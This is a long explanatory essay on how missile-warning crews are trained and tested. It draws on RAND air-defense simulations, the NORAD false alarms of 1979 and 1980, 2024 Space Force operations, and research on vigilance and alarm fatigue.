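The cost argument is stronger, though its supporters probably overstated it too. In 1952 RAND's president offered the Air Force simulated problems that would cost about $500 a session after the initial investment and be more complex than those it could stage with real aircraft. Baum cites an estimate that running the program across the continent for a year cost less than one live exercise with fifteen aircraft. That estimate is hard to reconcile with RAND's $13.2 million contract of July 1956, even though the contract also paid for programming SAGE. Still, no air force could have flown realistic raids against every station twice a month.

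### Exercises for the whole command

The same methods made much larger exercises possible. Around midnight on 8 June 1960, NORAD began Desk Top III, which simulated an attack by missiles and hundreds of bombers without any aircraft taking off on either side. Baum puts the number of participants at 15,000, from radar stations in the far north to Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The System Development Corporation had prepared 400 films and 50,000 maps for the exercise.

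An exercise of this size could test whether reports got through when the communication lines were overloaded, which no single station could do. But it was a poor test of whether crews could recognize an attack, because it opened with NORAD's commander, General Laurence Kuter, announcing by radio that the approaching tracks had been "positively identified as hostile aircraft". Crews no longer had to decide whether they were under attack, the most important question in early warning, and only had to track the raid and fight it. A designer could correct this by leaving out the announcement and, in some exercises, the attack itself.

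The timing was also risky. A summit between the United States and the Soviet Union had collapsed a few weeks earlier, and President Eisenhower had placed American forces on alert. The imaginary flights from Japan had shown that an exercise can look real to an opponent who overhears part of it.

Baum's account of Desk Top III comes from the company that supplied the exercise and gives no figures for how well crews performed. The company was still running the System Training Program for forces of many sizes in 1981, but very little is public about how missile-warning crews practised on shift in the 1970s and 1980s, what share of their drills contained an attack, or how often they gave the wrong answer. One reason is that NORAD controls the release of its own records and, in practice, those of the Air Defense Command from before NORAD existed. The System Development Corporation also destroyed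 many of the laboratory's papers. Conclusions about missile-warning drills in those decades therefore depend heavily on air-defense evidence from the 1950s and on investigations of things that went wrong.

### Satellite crews and the Iranian attacks of 2024

Crews who operate the American infrared warning satellites have a simulator at the Buckley base in Colorado. It copies their command center, and instructors can load many scenarios into it. When it opened, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it could train several crews of 26 operators at once. A whole crew can therefore practise together, as RAND's crews did, without sending false data through the equipment others are using to watch for real launches.

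In 2024, missile-warning crews in the US Space Force, which had taken over that mission from the Air Force, dealt with two real attacks. Iran launched about 300 missiles and drones at Israel in April and some 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October. Several of the crew members described the months between the attacks in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*.

The 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which had been on duty during the April attack, used data from it to build new training scenarios. Planners worked out procedures for handling many missiles at once, and the 11th Space Warning Squadron adopted some of the 2nd's techniques. A new rotation system gave squadrons time to train apart from daily operations, and crews also practised on slow days. They planned each simulated mission with the intelligence they would have had, ran it, and discussed it afterwards.

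Other changes were to software and procedures rather than drills. Software updates improved how the system presented data. The operations center in California that passes warnings to troops removed some data bottlenecks so that its staff and computers could record more events. Staff normally report from a script to make sure they miss nothing, but they had no time for all of it in a barrage, so they cut it down to the critical information and the people who needed it.

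The officers said that warning times and data quality were better in October. They gave no figures, and several things had changed at once, so the improvement cannot be credited to the new scenarios alone. The second attack was also a different kind of test, because it consisted almost entirely of ballistic missiles. The crews were expecting it, and a lieutenant who commanded the 11th Squadron's crew remembered "a lot of waiting" beforehand. The October attack is therefore fairly good evidence that the squadrons could process a large attack quickly, but almost no evidence of whether they would have rejected a convincing false alarm that night.

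The shorter report is a deliberate version of the shortcuts that RAND's crews discovered, and it made sense for theater warning, where speed comes first. Whether the crew can safely use it elsewhere depends on what the omitted lines were for. If one of them was a check on whether a second sensor had seen the launch, removing it would save a few seconds on every real missile but let through some false alarms that the full script would have stopped. An instructor can test this by running old false alarms through both versions.

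One officer said that after so much practice, the October response was "almost rote". A crew needs that kind of response when an attack resembles the drill, but it is less helpful when a false alarm does. Only the choice of drill scenarios can prepare a crew for such false alarms.

### Choosing the mix of scenarios

The designer of a set has to decide how many scenarios contain an attack, a harmless launch or no launch at all, and how good the crew's data will be. These are separate choices because an ambiguous track may be a real attack, and a computer may break down while missiles are in the air. The table uses an illustrative set of forty scenarios, not a standard one, to show how the choices affect one another.

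| What is really happening | Clear data | Ambiguous track | Equipment fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless launch | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| No launch | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40 |

A quarter of these scenarios are attacks, a far higher share than any crew will meet on watch. This is unavoidable, because if only one drill in a thousand contained an attack, a crew that ran two a month would practise on one about every 42 years. But a crew that expected attacks as often on watch would badly overreact. With the sensor from the earlier worked example, one confirmation would mean a 99.7% chance of attack in the drill, but about 0.1% on a peacetime watch.

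No practical mix can remove this difference, so the instructor has to address it openly. Before a session, the instructor can tell the crew what starting odds of an attack to assume, using a peacetime figure on some days and a crisis figure on others. The crew should also report what the sensors show and how reliable they are before saying whether it believes there is an attack. Skill in assessing the sensors carries over to real duty whatever the share of attacks in the drills, but skill in judging whether there is an attack carries over only if the crew can set aside the drill's odds.

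How the attacks are spread across sessions matters almost as much as how many there are. If a crew runs four scenarios per session and the instructor always includes exactly one attack, a crew that has seen three harmless scenarios knows that the fourth is an attack. If the instructor instead shuffles all forty scenarios across the ten sessions, about three sessions in ten will have no attack. Those sessions are useful even though they may feel wasted, because they teach the crew that a drill can end with nothing to report, as nearly every real shift does.

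Harmless launches make up the largest share of the simulated events because satellite crews see several even on a quiet shift. A crew that drilled only on attacks would learn to assume that any rocket it detects is an attack. But if every harmless launch comes from the same test range, the crew will learn to dismiss launches from that range, and an attacker could exploit this. The designer should vary the place, time and direction of harmless launches, and occasionally simulate an attack from a site the crew associates with harmless launches.

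Crews learn to wait if ambiguous tracks in drills always turn out to be harmless, and will then report a real attack too late, but they learn to report every such track if it always turns out to be a missile aimed at home. Writing scenarios in pairs with the same opening is a good way to avoid both errors. The Soviet training launch of March 1980, with its misleading early track, would make a suitable model. Later data would show the missile falling short in one version and continuing in the other. Since the crew cannot tell the two apart at first, the right early report in both is that there is a possible threat, with a statement of what would settle the question. Confidently declaring an attack in the first minute is a mistake even in the version where the missile keeps going.

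Equipment faults need the most care because a designer will be tempted to use them only to cause false alarms, which would teach crews that they can relax once they find a fault. In the table, two of the eight faults happen during an attack, the same one-in-four share as in the rest of the set, so a crew that finds a broken computer can't infer from it whether missiles are coming. In peacetime, a fault and an attack would rarely coincide by chance, but an attacker might cause the fault deliberately, so the crew still has to check what the working sensors show.

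## Teaching crews to test data that do not fit

A crew that suspects a computer fault has only a few minutes to check. When American crews saw strange displays in 1979 and 1980, they checked the sensors directly, compared the displays at different command posts, looked at whether the apparent raid was developing as a real one would, and waited for NORAD to state its confidence in the warning. Declassified memoranda describe some of these alarms almost minute by minute, so an instructor can see which checks worked and what slowed the crews down.

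Misleading data had troubled the network from the beginning. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Radar calculates distance from the delay of an echo, so a late echo from an earlier pulse can look like a much nearer object. Staff soon realized that the report was false. Brzezinski's *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), a memorandum to President Carter from his national security adviser, counted seven false alarms since 1960 and said that NORAD's stated confidence in an attack had been "no" each time.

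### The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980

In November 1979, NORAD was testing new warning software inside Cheyenne Mountain by simulating a world war on a backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* records that test data from the simulated attack entered the live system for three minutes on 9 November. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. NORAD never confirmed newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

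The false attack warnings of 1980 came from a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to test the lines. It had the same format as an attack report, with zeros in place of the missile counts. A faulty chip in the computer that prepared the message began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone took action, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

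The error returned on 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and lasted much longer. The timeline below combines the Department of Defense memorandum that Harold Brown sent to Carter with a NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The surviving accounts give different clock times but similar intervals.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
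| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, and soon 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
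| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| About 29 | NORAD formally states "no" confidence in the warning |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

There was another alarm on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed six and Maryland's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines.

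### Asking the sensors

In all three of the longer alarms, the satellites and radars detected no attack. Brown explained the November alarm in a memorandum to Carter. Odom, the White House aide who monitored such calls, attached it to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a note asking Brzezinski to forward it. Brown credited the direct lines from the sensors with exposing the error. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles approaching, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches.

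Brown also reported that the satellites and radars were working normally. Without that, their silence would have meant little, because a sensor that has lost power or its data line is silent whether or not there is an attack. The imaginary sensor in the earlier worked example was working but missed 5% of attacks, so its silence is about twenty times as likely when there is no attack as when there is one. Silence from two such independent sensors is about 400 times as likely. The real ratios were probably higher, because a raid of 200 missiles would be harder to miss than a single launch.

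A crew also has to know how soon each sensor should detect a missile. When SAC started its engines two minutes into the June alarm, the lack of satellite detections was already strong evidence against an attack. The lack of radar detections was only weak evidence, because Pave Paws could need up to five minutes to pick up a submarine's missile. An operator who calls a radar site should therefore ask whether anyone there sees a missile, whether the equipment is working, and whether a missile would be visible yet.

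Checking satellite data was the most reliable of the four checks. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four American and Soviet or Russian alarms, three of which were resolved because satellites had detected no launch. The check fails when a satellite causes the alarm, as in the Soviet alarm of 1983, when Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether to believe the warning.

A real but harmless launch could also mislead a crew checking an alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* notes that the Soviet Union was then testing 50 to 60 missiles a year, and raises the question of what would have happened if one had gone up during the June alarm. If the tests were spread evenly over the year, the chance of one starting in a given 32 minutes was about one in 300. That is small for a single alarm but high enough to justify a drill. In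 the drill, satellite data would show a launch, and the crew would have to notice that one missile heading for a test range did not confirm 200 heading for the United States.

### Comparing the command posts

On 3 June, SAC's display showed 200 missiles while displays at the Pentagon, in Maryland and at NORAD showed none. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD soon after the first numbers appeared and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. The senators found that the command posts based their judgment on three observations: the sensors had detected nothing, the displays differed from post to post, and the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce.

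The same comparison was far less useful in November 1979, because the simulated raid appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon together. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the spread of the warning made a local glitch seem unlikely. Officers who had learned that agreement between posts confirms an attack would have been badly misled, because all three posts were showing data from the same computer. Only the direct sensor data came from another source.

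Disagreement between posts is good evidence of a fault, but it doesn't rule out an attack, since a real one could begin while one post's display was broken. Agreement between posts is weak evidence of an attack.

The crew with the misleading display also changed between alarms, and in November it was NORAD's. In June, the false numbers entered the outgoing message after it had branched off from NORAD's displays, so those displays were correct and NORAD's crew could not see what it was sending to the other posts. Drill designers should therefore put the fault in a different place each time. If NORAD were right in every drill, the other posts would learn to defer to it, and NORAD's crew would learn to dismiss a worried call from SAC.

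### Watching how the raid develops

In a real attack the sensors would respond in a known order, from the satellites to Pave Paws and then the northern radars. A radar called PARCS would detect intercontinental missiles only near the end of their flight. On 21 June 1978 an alarm began with PARCS. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, considered an attack very unlikely from the beginning, because one of the last sensors in the sequence had responded and the earlier ones had not. NORAD found a computer mistake, and the conference ended after seven minutes. (Odom called it the third threat assessment call of the year, whereas Marsh's figures from NORAD show only two for the whole of 1978.)

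The June 1980 displays were also out of sequence. SAC's count of 2,020 missiles supposedly came from the northern radars, but the satellites should have detected a raid that large many minutes earlier. The Pentagon display went from 200 submarine-launched missiles to 220 intercontinental ones, all shown as having already landed. Intercontinental missiles take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, so they could not have landed so soon after the first warning, and nobody had reported an explosion.

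Crews can also test a warning by waiting to see whether the predicted impact occurs. On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brown, Brzezinski and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Waiting carried little risk in this case because the predicted target was open ocean. If the target had been Washington, the result would have come too late to be useful.

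In the Soviet training launch of March 1980, the missiles were real and the sensors had detected them correctly, so the crew had to rely on the missiles' track. The duty officers worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the officers might have avoided the conference altogether, but judged it prudent after listening in.

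Unlike the random twos of 1980 or a lone falling rocket, the simulation of November 1979 looked much like a war, because it was designed to imitate one. Wright describes a display with the marks of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missile silos. A crew that has practised on realistic simulated raids will find such a display especially convincing. Looking for an unnatural pattern therefore works well for detecting random faults but poorly for detecting exercise data mistaken for a real attack. It can also lead crews to dismiss a real attack, since a raid would seem to begin in the wrong place if the attacker had first blinded the satellites.

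### Stating confidence

After the other checks, NORAD had to state its judgment in a word or two that everyone on the call would understand. A medium or high assessment would have moved a threat assessment conference immediately to a missile attack conference. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) shows that NORAD gave separate ratings for its confidence in the warning system and its confidence that there was an attack.

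Confidence that a sensor is working is easy to confuse with confidence that an attack is under way. On the October 1979 call, Odom was alarmed to hear NORAD repeating that it had high confidence "in the system". A few weeks earlier, PARCS had reported a track with high confidence and was right, but the object was another piece of space debris. A sensor can be working and tracking a real object when there is no attack. Officers who practise these calls should have to give both ratings in full, in a form such as "the radar is working, and we do not believe this is an attack". The senior officials who join only at the higher levels also need to practise listening to these calls, perhaps more than the crews do, because they hear them so rarely.

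### Thirty-two minutes and four minutes

The crews reached the right conclusion on both 3 June and 6 June, but they finished much faster the second time.

| Interval | 3 June | 6 June |
|---|---|---|
| First false display to start of conference | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Start of conference to its end | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| First false display to end of conference | 32 minutes | 4 minutes |
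| First false display to NORAD's formal "no" | About 29 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| First false display to end of SAC's alert | 33 minutes | 17 minutes |

Of the 28 minutes saved, 12 came before the conference opened. On 3 June only SAC's display was wrong at first, and the Pentagon's duty officer called the conference two minutes after false numbers appeared on the Pentagon's display too. By 6 June the command posts also had their permanent voice circuits, which they could use to override false computer indications, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980).

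The crews also recognized the error. They had seen it three days before, and NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration in the hope of making it recur. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how fast they would have recognized an unfamiliar fault. Responding faster could even have been dangerous if they had dismissed the second warning merely because it resembled the first. Their quick decision was sound because NORAD again reported that the sensors had detected nothing.

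SAC's alert shortened far less and continued for 13 minutes after the conference ended. False numbers kept appearing until 14 minutes after the first display, and SAC stood its crews down three minutes later. SAC seems to have waited for the numbers to stop, even though NORAD had already said they meant nothing.

*False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a contemporary State Department memorandum (Bartholomew, 1980), gives a much shorter duration of about three minutes for each alarm. This probably refers to the time before officers recognized the data as false, which Brown put at two to three minutes, since the whole incident on 3 June must have lasted longer.

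### Conflicts in the record

The accounts of November 1979 disagree more seriously about whether the warning was judged false. Brown told Carter that the threat assessment conference had judged it false in less than six minutes. But according to the headline of a later National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded, eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, that an "attack was underway".

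The headline is very probably wrong. The Air Force Historical Foundation also gives eight minutes but reports the opposite conclusion, that NORAD was confident "no strategic attack was underway". The quotation may be missing a "no". NORAD officers also told Senator Hart that they had considered a false warning very probable almost from the start, and nobody convened a missile attack conference, which a medium or high assessment would have required. The six-minute and eight-minute figures can both be right if the people on the call reached their conclusion before NORAD gave its formal statement, as they did the following June.

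Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert that day. Kimball (2019), marking the anniversary for the Arms Control Association, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told the president in his memorandum that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered higher alert measures for nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but a secretary of defense would have taken a considerable risk by misinforming the president about this in a top-secret memorandum.

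Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, wrote in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski with a telephone call at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had not detected any launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980.

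The June alarm fits better, since it began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Odom monitored the conference, and SAC's count went from 200 to 2,020, close to the numbers Gates remembered. But the memoir also blames exercise tapes in the computer, which can only refer to November. Brzezinski or Gates most likely merged the two alarms in the retelling. For training, the order of events matters more than the date, because the official one step from the president heard the missile counts twice before hearing that the sensors had detected nothing. A caller following a good script would have reported both facts in the first call.

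Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading researcher on nuclear command, said that NORAD removed a crew for taking too long to reach its judgment. Neither Brown's memoranda nor Brzezinski's fact sheet supports this account. Brown wrote that people at every level had acted responsibly in November 1979, and the fact sheet praises the staff at every command center in June 1980. The account is unconfirmed, but it may still be true, because officials could have left a dismissal out of such papers. If it is true, every other crew would have learned that a quick answer was safer for their careers than a careful one.

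### What changed after June 1980

NORAD first changed its equipment, adding a display that let its crew see for the first time what it was sending to the other command posts. It also replaced the line-checking message with one that reported only the state of the communications system, so a stray digit could no longer turn a routine message into an attack report. If a message with missile numbers did go out, an alarm would sound at NORAD. GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning message. The Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million to keep tests away from live computers. NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the 1979 alarm, but its superiors refused for lack of funds.

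The most important new rule for crews concerned SAC's bombers. According to Budura's talking paper, SAC would not prepare its forces until it had received either a NORAD system confidence, apparently of medium or high, or data directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater describe the rule only as an instruction to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own.

Either condition alone was enough to let crews start engines. The rule would have kept the engines off on 3 and 6 June, when SAC had neither. It might well have allowed them to start on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook debris for a missile and NORAD was announcing high confidence in the system. The new rule guarded against faulty computers and communications, but it left crews no better protected than before against a sensor that misread a real object. That was a reasonable compromise for an action as minor and reversible as starting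 engines, and because direct data sufficed, SAC could still save its bombers if NORAD's computers failed during an attack.

The Joint Chiefs' staff then had to make sure that every command understood the new procedures. According to a progress report to Brown dated 14 June 1980, the director of operations sent a clarifying message on 12 June and went through the procedures with the commands in a conference call the next day. The government declassified the report in January 2025 but still withheld the passage that sets out the rules. A conference call may be enough to explain a rule to senior staff, but duty officers also need practice applying it to a false display in the middle of the night.

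Hart and Goldwater's list of technical studies suggests that most of the effort went into the computers themselves. It contains ten completed or continuing analyses of NORAD's computer system, mostly of chips, wiring and software. One, by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, examined how operators and machines worked together, but none was about training.

### Checklists and judgment

Brown concluded from the alarms that the automated parts of the system would sometimes produce misleading warnings, but that "human safeguards" would catch every one, whatever its cause. In Brown's view, there was no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data.

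Brown had good reason to trust people more than equipment. After the November alarm, he told Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Within four months, test data had twice entered the warning system as real, on 5 and 6 March 1980. After 3 June, NORAD installed software to catch the faulty message if it came back, but three days later the software missed it, and people recognized the error, as they had each time before.

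NORAD's correct judgment of seven false alarms does not show that it would always judge correctly. If the alarms were independent tests, seven correct answers would be consistent with a failure rate as high as one in three. None of the alarms came at the height of a crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have been jumpier during serious tension with Moscow, and that defense officials preferred to blame a chip or a tape rather than admit faults in the organization.

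Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, had raised a similar worry soon after the November alarm. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency about handling them" was disturbing. He was criticizing officials' attitude, not crews for checking their displays too little. Three more alarms in May and June supported his point that false alerts were not rare, but they don't show that the crews had become careless.

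Hart and Goldwater thought the crews had performed well, but were less sure how crews would handle the next alarm. They noted an "air of confusion" on 3 June after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. They argued that pressure would be so high in a real attack that officers would need a procedure worked out in advance. But no checklist could cover every situation, and the senators asked, without answering, whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a list and using their judgment.

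The two incidents in March 1980 show a checklist working well. For the test on 6 March, all participants had 72 hours' notice, warning lights at NORAD marked the test, and an open voice line connected the users. When an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent test data as real, everyone involved knew at once what had happened. NORAD's staff convened a missile display conference and gave their confidence ratings as the procedures required. But the conditions were easy because the crews knew when to expect simulated missiles. The same notice could lead them to dismiss a real launch during the test.

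On 3 June the procedures led to a larger response than the evidence justified. Nine minutes after NORAD assessed the data as false, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference automatically triggered protective measures, so Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours, even though none of the command posts believed there was an attack.

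SAC's behavior on 6 June supports the same conclusion. Its controller sounded the alarm again two minutes after the display changed, although the same fault had produced similar numbers three days earlier.

SAC could defend starting the engines even on doubtful data, because the step had little downside and SAC's standing order still required it. That defense covers the first few minutes on each day, but not the 13 minutes that SAC kept its crews on alert after the conference of 6 June ended, or the decision to close a false alarm by moving it up a level.

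Both problems come from procedures that set out how officers should respond to more evidence of an attack but gave them no quick way to act on evidence of a fault. The officers had already judged correctly but lacked an authorized step for reporting their conclusion. A checklist could include an entry such as "Displays disagree and working sensors show nothing: report a suspected fault, take no further protective measures, and check the sensors again every minute." Crews would then have to practise using it, including in drills where the sensors do begin to show missiles after the third or fourth check.

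That last kind of drill addresses the senators' hardest question, which was whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. On 3 June they may not have been able to. According to Budura's paper, NORAD switched off its output to the other posts for about six minutes while the cause was still unknown. SAC and the Pentagon would still have received data directly from the satellites and Pave Paws, but the northern radars reported only to NORAD. If those radars had detected intercontinental missiles during those minutes, someone at NORAD would have had to telephone the warning to people who had just spent a quarter of an hour establishing that the missiles on their screens did not exist. A crew can reduce that danger by having one officer only watch the sensors while the others look for the fault.

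## Keeping crews alert when nearly every alarm is false

The checks that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 work only if someone notices a problem and takes it seriously enough to investigate. On a quiet watch, an operator's attention may fade, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*, and a faint launch or a dead sensor may go unnoticed. On a busy watch, everyone hears the alarm, but after hundreds of false ones the crew may respond slowly or halfheartedly, which is known as *alarm fatigue* or the cry-wolf effect. A louder alarm may rouse a drowsy operator, but it won't restore a crew's trust in alarms.

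### Attention on a quiet watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched for German submarines by radar on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

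*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes an experiment with a plain dial that Mackworth built. Its pointer moved one step a second but skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. It recovered completely after the break.

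Mackworth also tried two variations on the two-hour watch. In one, participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. In the other, a second board showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told these participants to be on high alert and expect more signals while it was in the zone, but the briefing made no difference.

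The telephone call both interrupted and encouraged the participants, so the experiment can't show which helped. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, credits the interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The danger-zone result supports this explanation. If a commander tells a crew that the international situation is tense, the crew may therefore get no better at noticing signals, though it may become more ready to believe in an attack. The evidence is thin because Mackworth's participants had no real danger to fear.

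Researchers still disagree about what changes during a long watch. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's threshold for reporting a signal rose, so they became more reluctant to report doubtful ones. The same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that people's sensitivity fell, meaning they became worse at telling signals from other events. Some early researchers thought the threshold mattered more when events came slowly and sensitivity mattered more when they came fast, but later researchers have questioned whether sensitivity declines at all.

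*The vigilance decrement* raises the simpler possibility that people look away or daydream. Suppose an attentive operator reports 80% of signals and wrongly reports 5% of other events. If the operator stops watching for a fifth of the time, those rates fall to 64% and 4%. The standard formulas would show sensitivity dropping from 2.5 to 2.1 and the threshold rising from 0.4 to 0.7, although neither had changed while the operator was watching. When reports drop off late in a shift, an instructor should first check whether anyone was watching the screen, and only then consider retraining the crew to report more readily.

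### Rare targets

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts Mackworth's signals, which vanished in an instant, with an X-ray of a suitcase, which stays on the screen until the screener dismisses it. People miss rare targets more often than common ones even when they have time to look. In the best-known experiment, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that searchers missed rose from 7% to 30%.

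Experienced professionals make the same error. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. The rarity of cancer in normal screening may not explain the whole gap, because readers in the separate session also knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them.

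Targets far rarer than cancer are even harder to spot. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analyzed millions of trials from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In another study, closer to the conditions of a warning watch, participants monitored simulated security cameras for two hours. When only two threats appeared in that time, participants missed about 45% of them, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013).

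*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis of this research, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers raised their thresholds for reporting one by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average is probably lower, but the direction was consistent. The synthesis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

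Under the reporting formula, the threshold for declaring an attack should be higher when attacks are rare, but the formula does not apply to looking for one. A crew should demand strong evidence before it tells the president that missiles are coming, but very little before it telephones a radar site. Searchers who see few targets seem to raise both thresholds together, because they also give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. Training has to keep crews willing to investigate weak signals even as they demand strong evidence before declaring an attack.

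### What repeated false alarms do

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelling it. When the threat returned, they were less afraid and did less to protect themselves. In one version, three successive warnings gave volunteers three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, although they could safely have waited. Breznitz then looked for conditions in which fear would fade but protective behavior would not. Warning crews need such conditions, because being calm does no harm if they still make their calls.

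The first warning may matter as much for crews. If people settle on a response when an alarm begins, years of false alarms will do the most harm in the opening minute of a conference call.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If they expected a quarter to be true, they responded to about a quarter. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

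Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy unless people can tell which alarms are true. Someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will catch only a quarter of the real events. If one alarm in a thousand were real, a crew that matched would ignore 999 out of 1,000 real attacks. American procedures kept crews from ignoring alarms outright by requiring a conference for every possible threat, but the requirement could not ensure that officers asked searching questions on the call.

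*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) explains that false alarms make operators less willing to act when an alarm sounds, while misses make them less willing to relax when it is silent. A missile-warning crew has had thousands of false or harmless alerts and no missed nuclear attack, so by this account it will doubt the alarms and trust the silence too much. Crews therefore need some drills in which the system stays quiet during an attack and the only clue is a phone call from a radar site.

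### Controllers who did not stop responding

Air traffic control provides evidence from real operations, where computers warn controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records of 497 such alerts from five American facilities. For each, they determined whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft came too close.

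Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false, but controllers do not seem to have learned to ignore them. Facilities with more false alerts did not have slower responses to true ones, more true alerts without any response, or more cases of aircraft coming too close. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded.

That last finding probably explains most of the difference from the laboratory. Controllers watch the aircraft continuously, so an alert usually concerns a pair they already know about, and they don't have to decide whether to believe it. In experiments like Bliss's, people typically have little information except the alarm and its record. The stakes are also lower in a laboratory, where ignoring an alarm endangers nobody. Half of the controllers' alerts were true, a far better record than any missile-warning system has.

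The study covered only five facilities, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and the facilities may have differed in traffic or staffing as well as in their false alerts. A change of course is also an imperfect measure of attention, because a controller who checks an alert and correctly leaves both aircraft alone looks the same in the records as one who ignores it.

Other counts are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route facilities were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so they may have counted some true alerts as nuisances because controllers ignored them.

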